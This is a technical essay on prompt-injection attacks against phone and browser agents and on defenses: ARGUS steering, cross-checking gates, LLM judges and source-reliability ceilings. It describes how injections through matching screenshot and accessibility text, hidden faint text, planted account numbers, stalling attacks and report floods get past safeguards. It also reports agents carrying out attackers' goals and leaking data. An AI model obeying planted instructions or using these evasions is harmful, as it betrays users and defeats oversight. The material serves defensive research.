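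The 108 tasks combine nine everyday jobs, such as sending an email or adding a calendar event, with twelve malicious goals, such as leaking private data. Each agent works on an emulated Android phone. After every action, software checks the phone's state to see whether the agent has achieved the user's goal or the attacker's. The attacker can write messages, web pages and other content that the agent will come across, but can't change the user's request.

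To control for repetition, the researchers also showed the instruction twice in the same channel. They ran this comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the nine jobs.

| Where the instruction appeared | Attacker's goal achieved |
| --- | --- |
| Screenshot, once | about 28% |
| Screenshot, twice | about 28% |
| Interface text, once | 68.8% |
| Interface text, twice | 72.9% |
| Once in each | 85.4% |

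When the injected instruction appeared in both channels, the agent never completed the user's task. Repeating it in one channel had little effect, presumably because a model that ignores a sentence once tends to ignore it again. If the two channels gave the attacker two independent chances, the combined success rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.688) × (1 − 0.278), or about 77 percent. The observed rate was somewhat higher, at 85 percent.

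Wang and colleagues conclude that agreement across channels strengthens the attack beyond what repetition can explain. The direction of the result supports them, but the sample is small. Four jobs with twelve goals each make 48 runs, so the difference between 72.9 and 85.4 percent is six runs, which could be chance. They also report exactly 85.4 percent for a version that wraps the instruction in persuasive text. If the two-channel runs had that wrapping and the single-channel runs didn't, some of the gap would be due to the wording.

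In 30 of the 108 tasks, the attack failed when the instruction was only in the screenshot and when it was only in the interface text, but succeeded when it was in both. That many cases would be hard to explain if the second channel only gave the attack another independent chance to succeed. Some may still be ordinary variation between runs, and the paper doesn't count the tasks with the opposite pattern, where the attack succeeded through one channel but failed when both were used.

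A real attacker can inject an instruction into both channels with no extra work. The attacker writes a text message once, and the phone displays it on the screen and includes it in the interface description. The single-channel conditions are useful for separating the effects of each channel, but they are artificial and less typical of what an agent would encounter.

The main tests paired nine models with two agent frameworks, M3A and MobAgent, which prepare a model's inputs and carry out its actions. The attacker's success rate ranged from 12.0 to 85.2 percent and averaged about 50 percent under each framework.

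| Model | Attacker's success with MobAgent | Attacker's success with M3A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5V | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 39.8% | 12.0% |

The framework can matter as much as the model, and neither framework is safer overall. Attacks on GLM-4.6V succeeded much less often with M3A than with MobAgent, but often because the model couldn't operate the phone. With M3A, it completed none of the users' tasks, and its written reasoning adopted the attacker's goal in 78 percent of runs. Gemini 3 Flash with MobAgent is a better example of resistance, since it completed 55 percent of the users' tasks while under attack.

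Warnings in the prompt helped little. The researchers tested five kinds on GLM-4.5V with MobAgent, including markers around outside data and a structured safety check. The best one reduced the attacker's success rate from 83 to 70 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why agreement looks like evidence

Dempster's rule shows how an instruction that fails in each channel could succeed in both. Suppose the agent is judging the claim "this request comes from the user". The screenshot alone puts 0.6 on the claim and 0.4 on "don't know", and so does the interface text. Under Dempster's rule:

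combined mass on the claim = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

K = 0

If the agent acts only when the mass exceeds 0.8, it ignores the instruction when only one channel contains it but obeys it when both do, as happened in the 30 tasks. An alarm based on the degree of conflict does not go off because the channels don't contradict each other. If one person wrote the instruction in both channels, the second copy adds no evidence and the mass should stay at 0.6, which is what Denœux's cautious rule would give.

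The masses are invented, and the phone experiment measured actions, not beliefs, so this is only a possible mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared what the agents did in each condition and suggest another, in which the copy on the screen ties the instruction to the current app, while the copy in the interface text is easy for the model to interpret and act on. Both could be at work.

Likelihood ratios show how much the agreement should count. In the supplier example, A is the claim that the supplier has moved to a new account. A report of A had a likelihood ratio of 9.1 to 1 when the channel was 99 percent accurate and had a 10 percent chance of being under an attacker's control.

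Now suppose a second channel also reports A. If the same attacker would control both channels, there is a 10 percent chance that both reports are forged and a 90 percent chance that both are honest and independent:

(0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1) = 0.98209 / 0.10009 ≈ 9.8

The second channel raises the ratio only from 9.1 to 9.8, because it helps to rule out an honest error but not a forgery. If the channels would need separate attackers, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the ratios multiply:

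(0.991 / 0.109)² ≈ 83

With the payer's starting odds of 1 to 19, one report gives a 32 percent probability that the supplier has moved. Two reports give 34 percent if the channels share an attacker and 81 percent if the attackers are independent. An agent that wrongly assumes independence would therefore accept the new account when it should still reject it.

Most pairs of channels fall between these extremes. Let *j* be the chance that an attacker controls both channels, and keep the chance for each one at 10 percent. The ratio for two matching reports of A becomes:

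[j + 2(0.1 − j) × 0.99 + (0.8 + j) × 0.99²] / [j + 2(0.1 − j) × 0.01 + (0.8 + j) × 0.01²]

The three terms in each half cover the cases where the attacker controls both channels, only one, or neither.

| Chance that an attacker controls both | Ratio for two matching reports | Probability that the supplier has moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.8 | 34% |
| 5% | 19 | 50% |
| 2% | 45 | 70% |
| 1% (independent attackers) | 83 | 81% |
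| 0.1% | 321 | 94% |

The ratio can never exceed 1/*j*, because the denominator is always at least *j*, the chance that one attacker controls every channel that agrees. That chance therefore limits the value of agreement. For the page and text layer of one PDF, or the screenshot and interface text of one message, *j* is almost as large as the chance of an attack on either channel. It is much smaller for an invoice and the payer's own accounts. If *j* is 0.1, the ceiling is 10 to 1, and adding a third or fourth channel with the same author doesn't raise it. One attack can still compromise them all, which is a common-mode failure, just as one bad wash can jam every vane on an aircraft.

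The same problem arises when the sources are other agents. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an online auction in which a seller controls a group of agents that bid and comment. A buyer sees many apparently separate participants who want the item and concludes that it is valuable, although no new information about the item has appeared. They call this manufactured consensus and propose that agents record the evidence behind each belief so that software can check whether the sources are independent.

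### Belief and authority

This arithmetic can limit the harm from a false account number that appears in both the page and the text layer, because the harm comes from the agent believing the number. It can't establish whether an instruction such as "forward this file" has any authority, even if the agent is certain that the words appear in both channels.

Evidence is relevant to an instruction only through claims about it, such as "the user wrote this" or "the user would want this". Attackers can try to make those claims believable. One persuasive wrapping in the phone experiment presents the attacker's goal as an urgent request the user has already approved. Another presents it as the natural next step of the current task, and adding this wrapping raised the success rates of six attacks by 5.6 to 16.7 percentage points. Matching copies of an instruction in two channels might make such claims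 more convincing.

In the controls on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single copy of the injected instruction in the interface text achieved the attacker's goal in 68.8 percent of runs. Those failures occur because the model treats text it reads as instructions. Double-counted evidence can explain at most the remaining 17 points or so, and some of those may be due to chance or wording. An agent that combined evidence from the two channels perfectly would therefore still have failed most of the time.

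Recognizing the danger doesn't always stop an agent either. With MobAgent, Gemini 3 Flash noted the risk in its reasoning before about 16 percent of the harmful steps it took.

### How well current models resist

The phone experiment mostly used smaller or older models, and resistance in the leading ones improved quickly during 2026. VentureBeat reported results from the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the developer describes the model's tests. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

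Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the model's largest safety gains for agents were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browser use. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

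TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also reports low success rates for instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material that an agent reads. On average, these attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. When attackers addressed Sol directly, as a user would, about 0.05 percent of attacks succeeded. Newer models have followed, including GPT-6 Astra in September, so resistance may have improved further.

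Outside researchers found larger weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reported that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80 percent of the time. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed.

The outcome also depends on what the attacker asks for. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested whether models resist instructions close to the user's task as well as they resist unrelated ones. If a user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m., an unrelated instruction might be to print "HACKED", while a close one might be to give the start time as 11 a.m. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks such as answering questions from a document.

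| Model | Unrelated goal | Close to the task but wrong | Close to the task but harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |

The gap was also large for agents that use tools. In AgentDyn, a set of tasks in shopping, software development and daily life, planted instructions unrelated to the user's goal never worked on Claude Opus 5, but those with a goal close to the user's worked in 16.5 percent of tests. In a banking example from another set of tasks, the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0 and the planted instruction changes it to 51.0.

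These models may do better in practice, because Gong and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning switched off and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with little reasoning. But each attack was also just one plain sentence, not adapted to a particular model. The wrong but related goals also resemble false data more than commands, which may be why models trained to reject obvious commands failed to reject them.

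All the injections in that study were text. The broader rates for Claude and GPT-5.6 cover agents that receive many kinds of input, so they don't show how much an instruction gains from appearing in both the screenshot and the page's text. The phone experiment isolates that effect, but on weaker models, so its 85 percent figure may not hold for Opus 5. The zero in 129 browser scenarios doesn't show that two-channel attacks no longer work.

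### Steering the model back to its user

Developers can reduce the authority problem inside the model. Meta-SecAlign is trained to follow trusted instructions and ignore those in outside data. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, instead changes the model's internal calculations as it runs, without retraining it.

ARGUS uses a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that it passes from one layer to the next. Lu and colleagues gave models inputs with a planted instruction and recorded the activations in two cases, when the answer followed the user and when it followed the attacker. A simple linear classifier, called a probe, could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly in most layers. For an activation *a*, the probe calculates:

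score = w · a + b

Here w and b are numbers learned from the examples. A positive score means that the model is following the planted instruction, and a negative score means that it is following the user. ARGUS then shifts the activation:

new activation = a − α × w

α = max(0, (score + τ) / ‖w‖²)

This choice of α moves the score to −τ, where τ is a safety margin. If the margin is 2 and the score is 3, the shift brings the score to −2. If the score is already −5, α is 0 and the score stays the same. A larger shift would also work against the attack, but Lu and colleagues found that it makes the model worse at the user's task. They therefore searched several directions that separate the two cases for the one that harms task performance least, and applied a fixed shift only to the first word of the answer.

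The steering starts only if another probe, in an early layer, detects a planted instruction. A final probe in a late layer checks the result, and if the model is still following the attacker, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal. The whole process adds only a few milliseconds.

| | Image | Video | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted instruction carried out, no defense | 25.1% | 28.2% | 12.6% |
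| Planted instruction carried out, with ARGUS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| User's question answered correctly under attack, no defense | 30.9% | 25.4% | 45.6% |
| User's question answered correctly under attack, with ARGUS | 46.3% | 37.8% | 58.0% |
| User's question answered correctly with no attack or defense | 49.6% | 37.6% | 65.7% |

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and ARGUS worked similarly well on three others of about the same size. By comparison, telling the image model to ignore any instructions in the picture raised the attack's success rate from 25.1 to 31.5 percent. Using a second model to erase the planted text from the picture stopped every attack but took about 13 seconds per image.

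In principle, ARGUS has an advantage against two-channel attacks because it acts on the model's internal state after the inputs have been combined. It doesn't need to compare the channels or decide which to trust. But Lu and colleagues tested images, video and sound separately, with one planted instruction at a time, and left more complicated cases to future work.

They also did not test an *adaptive* attacker, who knows about a defense or learns from repeated failures. Every test attack told the model to ignore other instructions and then asked it to print a random string. The wording and the goal differed from those in training, so the probes did generalize to some extent. Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker without access to the model's internals would struggle to get around the steering. That is plausible for a single attempt, but an attacker can try many versions and keep whichever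 works. Anthropic tests its browser agent against this kind of attacker, which combines many techniques already known to be effective.

Repeated attempts can make a large difference, as the rise from 17.8 to 78.6 percent for Opus 4.6 shows. Meta-SecAlign's rise from 3.2 to 36.7 percent required no adaptation, only an attacker's goal closer to the user's task. ARGUS might have a similar weakness, since its probes learned from examples in which following the user and following the attacker led to clearly different answers.

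Planted data is even harder to catch with a probe that distinguishes the user's instructions from the attacker's. If a model reads a false account number in both the page and the text layer and then pays that account, it is still following the user's instructions, so there is no attacker's instruction for the probe to detect.

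## A gate that checks the screen against the page's code

ARGUS changes a model's internal calculations, which doesn't help when the model correctly follows its user's instructions but uses a false account number. A *gate* works outside the model and either allows each action the model proposes, blocks it or asks the user about it. One recent design decides by comparing the picture of a page with the page's code. In its developers' tests, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions when it used every channel, but missed 40 percent of one type of attack when it used only one channel. The comparison works only if an attacker can't alter all the channels together, and the gate sometimes stops legitimate work.

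### Three descriptions of one screen

A browser turns a page's code into the *DOM*, a tree of elements such as headings, links and buttons. It uses the DOM to draw the picture that a screenshot captures and to build an accessibility tree, which gives each element's name and role. Phone agents read a similar tree.

These descriptions often differ without any tampering. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a 2024 collection of Android screens used to train and test agents. Among elements that show no text, such as icons, only 57 percent had the written description they need to appear meaningfully in the tree. Among input controls, such as text fields and switches, the figure was 27 percent, or 31 percent counting hint text. Some of the undescribed images may be decorative, so true coverage is probably a little higher. A gate that rejected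 every textless element without a description would reject 43 percent of them, almost always wrongly.

An agent can also cause the difference itself. *Coati* (2026) describes an Android agent whose own floating window covered the app it was operating. Android marked the elements underneath as invisible, which left 2 of 63 in the accessibility tree. When the developers let touches pass through the window, 62 of the 63 came back.

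A page's code normally contains text that the screen doesn't show, including programmers' comments and descriptions of images. Some sites also disguise digits with a custom font, much as the manipulated PDFs do. The agent described in *WebFovea* (2026) came across a line in which only 3.5 percent of the characters were disguised, but those characters made up the value it needed.

Attackers can hide an instruction among these ordinary differences. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) built an Android app that showed harmless text on the screen and put an instruction only in the accessibility tree. The instruction was to open the phone's settings and report a build number. The agent framework MobileRun followed it in 19 of 20 trials with the model Gemma4:31B and in 13 of 20 with Qwen3.6:35B.

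In half of those trials the agent also received a screenshot, from which the instruction was missing. This made little difference:

| Model | Attack succeeded, tree only | Attack succeeded, tree and screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4:31B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3.6:35B | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model with both views doesn't necessarily compare them. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend a separate check for text that is in the tree but not on the screen, but haven't yet tested one.

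Screenshots can also contain hidden text. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) put text too faint for people to notice on phone screens. Six VLMs read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. The test did not measure whether the models obeyed the text, but it shows that a screenshot is not a reliable record of what the user saw.

Finally, the screenshot and the code can come from different moments. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that changes a web page's code after the agent takes its screenshot but before it clicks, without changing any pixels on the screen. In all 45 trials the click sent data to the attacker, though the attacker must already have code running in the user's session. A gate therefore has to read the code immediately before the click, because an earlier reading may be out of date.

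### Following one click through the gate

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a design called *evidence-carrying agents* for cases where a model takes a harmful action based on a false claim about the screen, whether an attacker planted the claim or the model hallucinated it. The model may propose any action, but nothing it writes counts as evidence that the action is safe.

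Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill on the provider's website. The model finds a button labeled "Pay now" and proposes to click it. The gate first looks up the *action schema* for a click, a fixed list of three facts that must be true before the click is allowed: an element with this label exists at this position, the label matches the user's task, and the element comes from a safe source.

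Separate programs called verifiers then look for evidence of each fact. One reads the DOM, another recognizes text in the screenshot, and a third reads the accessibility tree. When a verifier finds support for a fact, it issues a certificate, which records what it found and where, how confident it is, when it looked, and whether the source is trusted. The gate compares the certificates with the list:

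| Fact | Provider's own button | Copy of the button in an advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pay now" is at this position | Certified | Certified |
| The label matches the task | Certified | Certified |
| The element comes from a safe source | Certified, since the browser loaded it from the provider's domain | Not certified, since the browser loaded it from an advertiser's domain |
| Decision | Allow | Block |

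The gate allows an action only if it has a good enough certificate for every fact. It asks the user if evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks the action if evidence contradicts it or a required proof of origin is missing. It then records the decision and the certificates so an engineer can later find which fact or verifier was at fault.

The verifiers would contradict each other on the invoice whose image shows 4417 and whose text layer contains 9052, so the gate would block the payment. If the forger put 9052 in both places, the verifiers would agree. Zhang, Zheng and Yang's schema for sending an email requires a trusted recipient, and a payment schema could do the same. Evidence that the recipient is trusted has to come from outside the file, such as from the user's request or a list of approved accounts, so comparing the image with the text layer can't provide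 it.

### How much a second verifier adds

Let ε be the chance that a verifier certifies a false fact. If the gate requires m verifiers to agree and their errors are independent, the chance that they all certify it is:

ε(all) = ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₘ

If three verifiers have error rates of 2, 5 and 10 percent, multiplying the rates gives a 0.01 percent chance that all three accept a false fact. Zhang, Zheng and Yang call this product an upper bound and state it for *pairwise* independence, meaning that any two verifiers' errors are unrelated. That is enough for two verifiers, but with three or more the formula requires mutual independence, meaning that each verifier's errors are also unrelated to any combination of the others' errors. Suppose two verifiers each err half the time, independently, and a third errs exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Every pair is independent,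 but all three err together a quarter of the time, twice the one eighth that the product gives.

An attacker who can write to several channels breaks both kinds of independence. If there is a 1 percent chance that one attacker controls the channels behind the first two verifiers and can fool both, the chance of a joint error is at least 1 percent. Multiplying their error rates of 2 percent and 5 percent would give only 0.1 percent.

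The product also includes only the verifiers that report on the fact. To certify a source as safe, the gate needs at least one verifier to mark it as trusted and none to mark it as untrusted, so a verifier that finds nothing doesn't count against the action. If the second and third verifiers find nothing, the error rate rises 200-fold, from 0.01 percent to the first verifier's 2 percent. Missing descriptions are common enough on Android that this could happen without an attacker, and an attacker might be able to cause it.

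False certificates are only one way for a bad action to get through. The schema may leave out a fact that matters, or the software may have a bug. Zhang, Zheng and Yang add these together:

chance of wrongly allowing an action ≤ chance of a missing fact + chance of a bug + sum of ε over the false facts

If the chance of a missing fact is 1 percent, the chance of a bug is 0.1 percent, and the action depends on two false facts with an ε of 0.01 percent each, the total is 1.12 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the schema, so a fourth verifier would hardly help. The last term could also be reduced from the sum of the ε values to the smallest one, because the gate would have to accept every false fact to allow the action.

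### What the tests found

Zhang, Zheng and Yang generated 200 tasks for their main test of the whole system. Sixty were harmless, 70 contained planted instructions, and 70 tried to give the model a false belief. When the gate used all three channels, it allowed every harmless task and none of the 140 unsafe actions. When it used only one, 40 percent of the false-belief attacks succeeded. With no failures in 140 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.67 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

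They also attacked the verifiers directly. At first, 15 percent of 1,500 attacks got past the gate. After four repairs, such as detecting look-alike letters and checking the accessibility tree against the DOM, none of 1,700 did. Four of the five kinds of attack on the accessibility tree still got past its verifier every time, but the gate stopped them because it also checked the other channels. This is good evidence that cross-checking helps when an attacker controls only one channel.

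However, when Zhang, Zheng and Yang attacked both the accessibility tree and the text in the screenshot, without the repairs for either, all 100 attempts passed the gate. Three other joint attacks, on repaired channels, failed in all 300 attempts in total. The researchers say both results match the product bound, since 1 × 1 is 1 and 0 × 0 is 0. But an event that always or never happens is independent of everything else, so these tests can't show how often verifiers fail together when each fails only some of the time.

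A developer could instead ask another language model to judge whether an action is safe. A GPT-5.4 judge allowed 99 percent of the unsafe actions, although its instructions warned that web pages and emails might contain attacks. Four improved versions did somewhat better, but the best, which reconsidered its verdict in a second round, still allowed 79 percent and also blocked 29 percent of harmless actions. Taking a majority vote of five answers from one version left the share of unsafe actions allowed at 88 percent, probably because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

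The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the gate had information about sources that they lacked. In a smaller test, a judge with a different prompt allowed none of 40 ordinary unsafe actions, the same result as the gate, but it allowed 7 of 30 designed to look trustworthy. In four of those seven, the user's request named the untrusted website. The gate blocked all 30 because it checked a list of approved domains, but the same rule would block an honest request to pay a company that isn't on the list yet.

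In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got worse results from similar checks. They placed fake cookie notices inside advertising banners, so that an agent trying to dismiss the notice would click the advertisement. Comparing the screenshot with the DOM stopped the attack when the code identified the banner as an advertisement, but failed with a type of banner whose code the attacker could disguise as a cookie notice. In another attack, small changes to a banner's pixels caused the agent's vision model to choose the wrong place to click. The attack also got past a second model that checked the first one's answer, even when the check was strict enough to raise many false alarms.

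Zhang, Zheng and Yang acknowledge that much remains untested. They wrote the attacks and the 200 tasks themselves. A larger test, on 7,488 tasks from existing benchmarks, assumed that every certificate was correct, so its perfect score confirms only that the gate follows its own rules. They don't claim protection against new attacks on the verifiers or against an attacker who controls several sources of evidence.

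The system also has only five schemas, for clicking, typing, opening an address, sending, and extracting data. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 other tools, it included only 46 percent of the 50 facts that experts considered necessary, or 88 percent under looser matching. Attack tests and an expert's review filled in the rest. This took less than a minute of the expert's time per tool, but it relies on the expert to notice what is missing.

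### When to act, ask or stop

A gate has three options, and which one is best depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if the agent takes a wrong action, and D the cost of failing to take a right one. Asking someone costs c, and that person mistakenly approves a wrong action with probability e. If we assume that the person always approves a right action, the expected costs are:

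acting: p × L

asking: c + p × e × L

stopping: (1 − p) × D

Acting is cheaper than asking when p × L is less than c + p × e × L. Stopping is cheaper than asking when (1 − p) × D is less than c + p × e × L. Solving each for p gives the rule:

act if p < c / ((1 − e) × L)

stop if p > (D − c) / (D + e × L)

ask if p is in between

Suppose the agent wants to pay a $10,000 invoice, and there is a 10 percent chance that the account is wrong. Asking costs $5, and failing to pay a genuine invoice on time costs $50. If the agent schedules the payment for next week, someone can still cancel it, and a mistake costs only $20 of staff time. If it sends an immediate, irreversible transfer, a mistake costs the full $10,000.

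| Action | Act | Ask someone who misses 10% of mistakes | Ask someone who misses 1% | Stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule a payment (reversible) | $2 | $5.20 | $5.02 | $45 |
| Send a transfer (irreversible) | $1,000 | $105 | $15 | $45 |

The agent should schedule the payment without asking. For the transfer, the best choice depends on whom it can ask. A user who sees only the forged invoice may well approve the transfer, and if that user misses 10 percent of mistakes, stopping is better than asking. Someone who phones the supplier on a known number will catch nearly all mistakes, so asking that person is the best option. The agent should send the transfer without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.05 percent.

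Asking is therefore most useful for a middle range of losses. With a 10 percent chance of a mistake and a reviewer who misses 10 percent of mistakes, asking is best when the possible loss is between about $56 and $4,000. If the reviewer misses only 1 percent, the range extends to $40,000. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that check their stored information before using it. Above a certain loss, an imperfect check is wasted because no result would lead the agent to act.

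This differs from the rule in Zhang, Zheng and Yang's gate, under which an agent with incomplete evidence asks the user only when the action is reversible. In the example, asking about the reversible payment wastes about 3 dollars, while a good check on the irreversible one saves 985 dollars compared with acting without one. Their rule makes sense if the user has no better information than the agent. They separately recommend that people confirm transfers and other high-impact actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, likewise counts asking for confirmation before an irreversible step as correct.

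A gate also has to combine the uncertainty about separate facts. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers a voice assistant that must be right about whether someone was speaking to it, who it was, and what they said. If each judgment is 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is only about 86 percent. The same applies to the three facts behind a click. A gate that accepts each fact at 95 percent could allow a transfer with a 14 percent chance of error, nearly 300 times the limit in the example.

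### False alarms and tired reviewers

In a test with a real browser, the evidence-carrying gate blocked all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five to the user because it couldn't verify the website's domain. That is a false-alarm rate of 14 percent, though the sample is small. At that rate, if one action in 10,000 were an attack, the gate would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every real one.

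People who receive that many requests may stop reading them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes this approval fatigue in a list of threats compiled with the help of AI, and suggests that attackers could time a dangerous request to arrive during a busy period. The paper doesn't measure the effect. Under the cost rule, if fatigue raises the share of mistakes a reviewer misses from 1 to 10 percent, the expected cost of asking about the transfer rises from 15 to 105 dollars, and the agent would do better to stop.

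An agent can make fewer requests by first trying to resolve the mismatch itself, for example by taking a new screenshot and a new copy of the code at the same time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long an agent should keep looking before it turns to a person. In one example, it should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. Looking again can't replace a phone call, because a forgery usually stays the same from one check to the next.

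The model shouldn't decide which actions need confirmation, either. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that hidden text can make a dangerous action look routine to the model, which then doesn't request confirmation. A gate can avoid this by requiring confirmation for certain kinds of action, such as any transfer above a fixed amount, regardless of how the model interprets the screen.

### Conflicts made to stall the agent

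A gate could avoid all these questions with a simple tie-break, such as always trusting the screen, but an attacker could exploit that as easily as a model's known preference for text or images. The evidence-carrying gate instead blocks the action if any channel reports an untrusted source, so it doesn't have to choose between channels. This gives each channel a veto, as Dempster's rule does, but here a veto can only stop a payment, not redirect it.

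An attacker may only want to stop a payment. A competitor who can add one contradictory number to a supplier's invoices could delay every payment to that supplier, at a cost of up to 50 dollars each in the example. The forgery doesn't have to be convincing, because any visible contradiction is enough to stop the payment.

Attackers can also stall gates that use a language model. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that planted text can draw a model-based safety check into extremely long reasoning, making it up to 148 times slower. Some systems let an action through when the check times out, so an attack can succeed by delaying the check. The evidence-carrying gate compares certificates by fixed rules, so it can't get caught in long reasoning, though a contradiction still stops it. The whole process took less than 200 milliseconds per task in the main test.

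Waiting for a person creates the same risk if the system approves requests that nobody answers. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a request submitted on a Friday with a two-hour limit, which the system would approve before anyone returned on Monday. They recommend rejecting unanswered requests. For an invoice, that means accepting a late fee to avoid an irreversible loss. To limit the damage, the agent can hold only the disputed invoice, continue with the rest, and tell the user the two conflicting account numbers and where each came from.

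## Systems that limit a channel by who could have written it

A gate that compares the screen with the page's code misses a forgery that appears in both. Other systems set a limit in advance on how much each party can change the agent's beliefs or actions, and apply it to anything that party could have written, however convincing it looks. In 2026 tests, one such limit kept fifty copies of a false claim from changing an agent's memory, and another cut the success rate of attacks on tool-using agents from 85 to 2 percent. Both depend on correct labels for who wrote what, and software easily loses those labels. Authorship also can't settle every case, since a self-driving car should usually obey a road sign even though it can't identify who put it there.

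### A ceiling that wording can't raise

An agent with long-term memory has to decide whether a new claim should replace an old one. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with Bayes' theorem. Singh first had a language model estimate each claim's reliability from its wording, so that "I think" counted for less than "confirmed". In four sets of invented conversations with contradictory claims, Nous always picked the current value, while a memory that kept the newest claim averaged 67 percent accuracy. But in a fifth set, where the false claims sounded confident and the true ones hesitant, Nous was wrong every time. An attacker can easily create that situation, since planted claims in an official tone received an average reliability estimate of 0.96.

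Nous therefore also gives each source a ceiling that depends on the channel it arrives through:

reliability = the lower of the source's ceiling and the apparent confidence of the wording

Hesitant wording can still lower a claim's reliability, but confident wording can't raise it above the ceiling. If a fact has two candidate values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds on the value it names by r / (1 − r).

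Suppose the supplier's account ends in either 4417 or 9052, and the memory starts with even odds. It receives four reports of 4417 from trusted sources, each with a reliability of 0.9. Each report multiplies the odds on 4417 by 9, bringing them to 6,561 to 1. The memory then receives a web page containing the text "Confirmed: the account now ends in 9052." If wording alone determined the page's reliability, it would be 0.96. The page would then multiply the odds on 9052 by 24, and three such pages would outweigh the four trusted reports. With web pages capped at a reliability of 0.2, the page instead multiplies the odds on 9052 by 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, so the odds on 4417 rise to 26,244 to 1.

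Singh simulated floods of false reports against a belief supported by four trusted reports. The false reports came through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2, and each figure covers 400 trials.

| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust confident wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
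| Apply the source's ceiling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false reports the same ceiling as the true ones, the attack again succeeded every time. The protection therefore comes from the ceilings, not from Bayes' theorem.

### Where the guarantee fails

According to Singh, the defense holds against any number of reports if the channel's ceiling is 0.5 or lower, and fails above about 0.55. In the supplier example, a report at 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1, so it changes nothing. Above 0.5, every report helps the attacker a little, and the effects multiply.

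| Ceiling for the attacker's channel | Effect of each report on the odds of 9052 | Odds after 50 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | × 1 | 6,561 to 1 for 4417 |
| 0.52 | × 1.08 | 120 to 1 for 4417 |
| 0.55 | × 1.22 | 3.5 to 1 for 9052 |
| 0.60 | × 1.5 | about 97,000 to 1 for 9052 |

With these numbers, fifty reports overturn the belief if the ceiling is above 0.544. A ceiling between 0.5 and 0.544 protects the belief only because the attacker stops at fifty. At 0.51, the attacker needs 220 reports, which a program can easily post as comments.

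The neutral reliability of 0.5 also assumes two candidate values. With n candidates, Nous spreads the remaining probability over the other n − 1, so a report multiplies the odds by r × (n − 1) / (1 − r) and is neutral at a reliability of 1/n. With six candidate accounts, a report through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.25, and 40 such reports would overturn odds of 6,561 to 1. An attacker might create the extra candidates by planting decoy numbers, since Nous adds every new value it receives to the list. Singh's tests don't cover this because they use only one false value and one true one.

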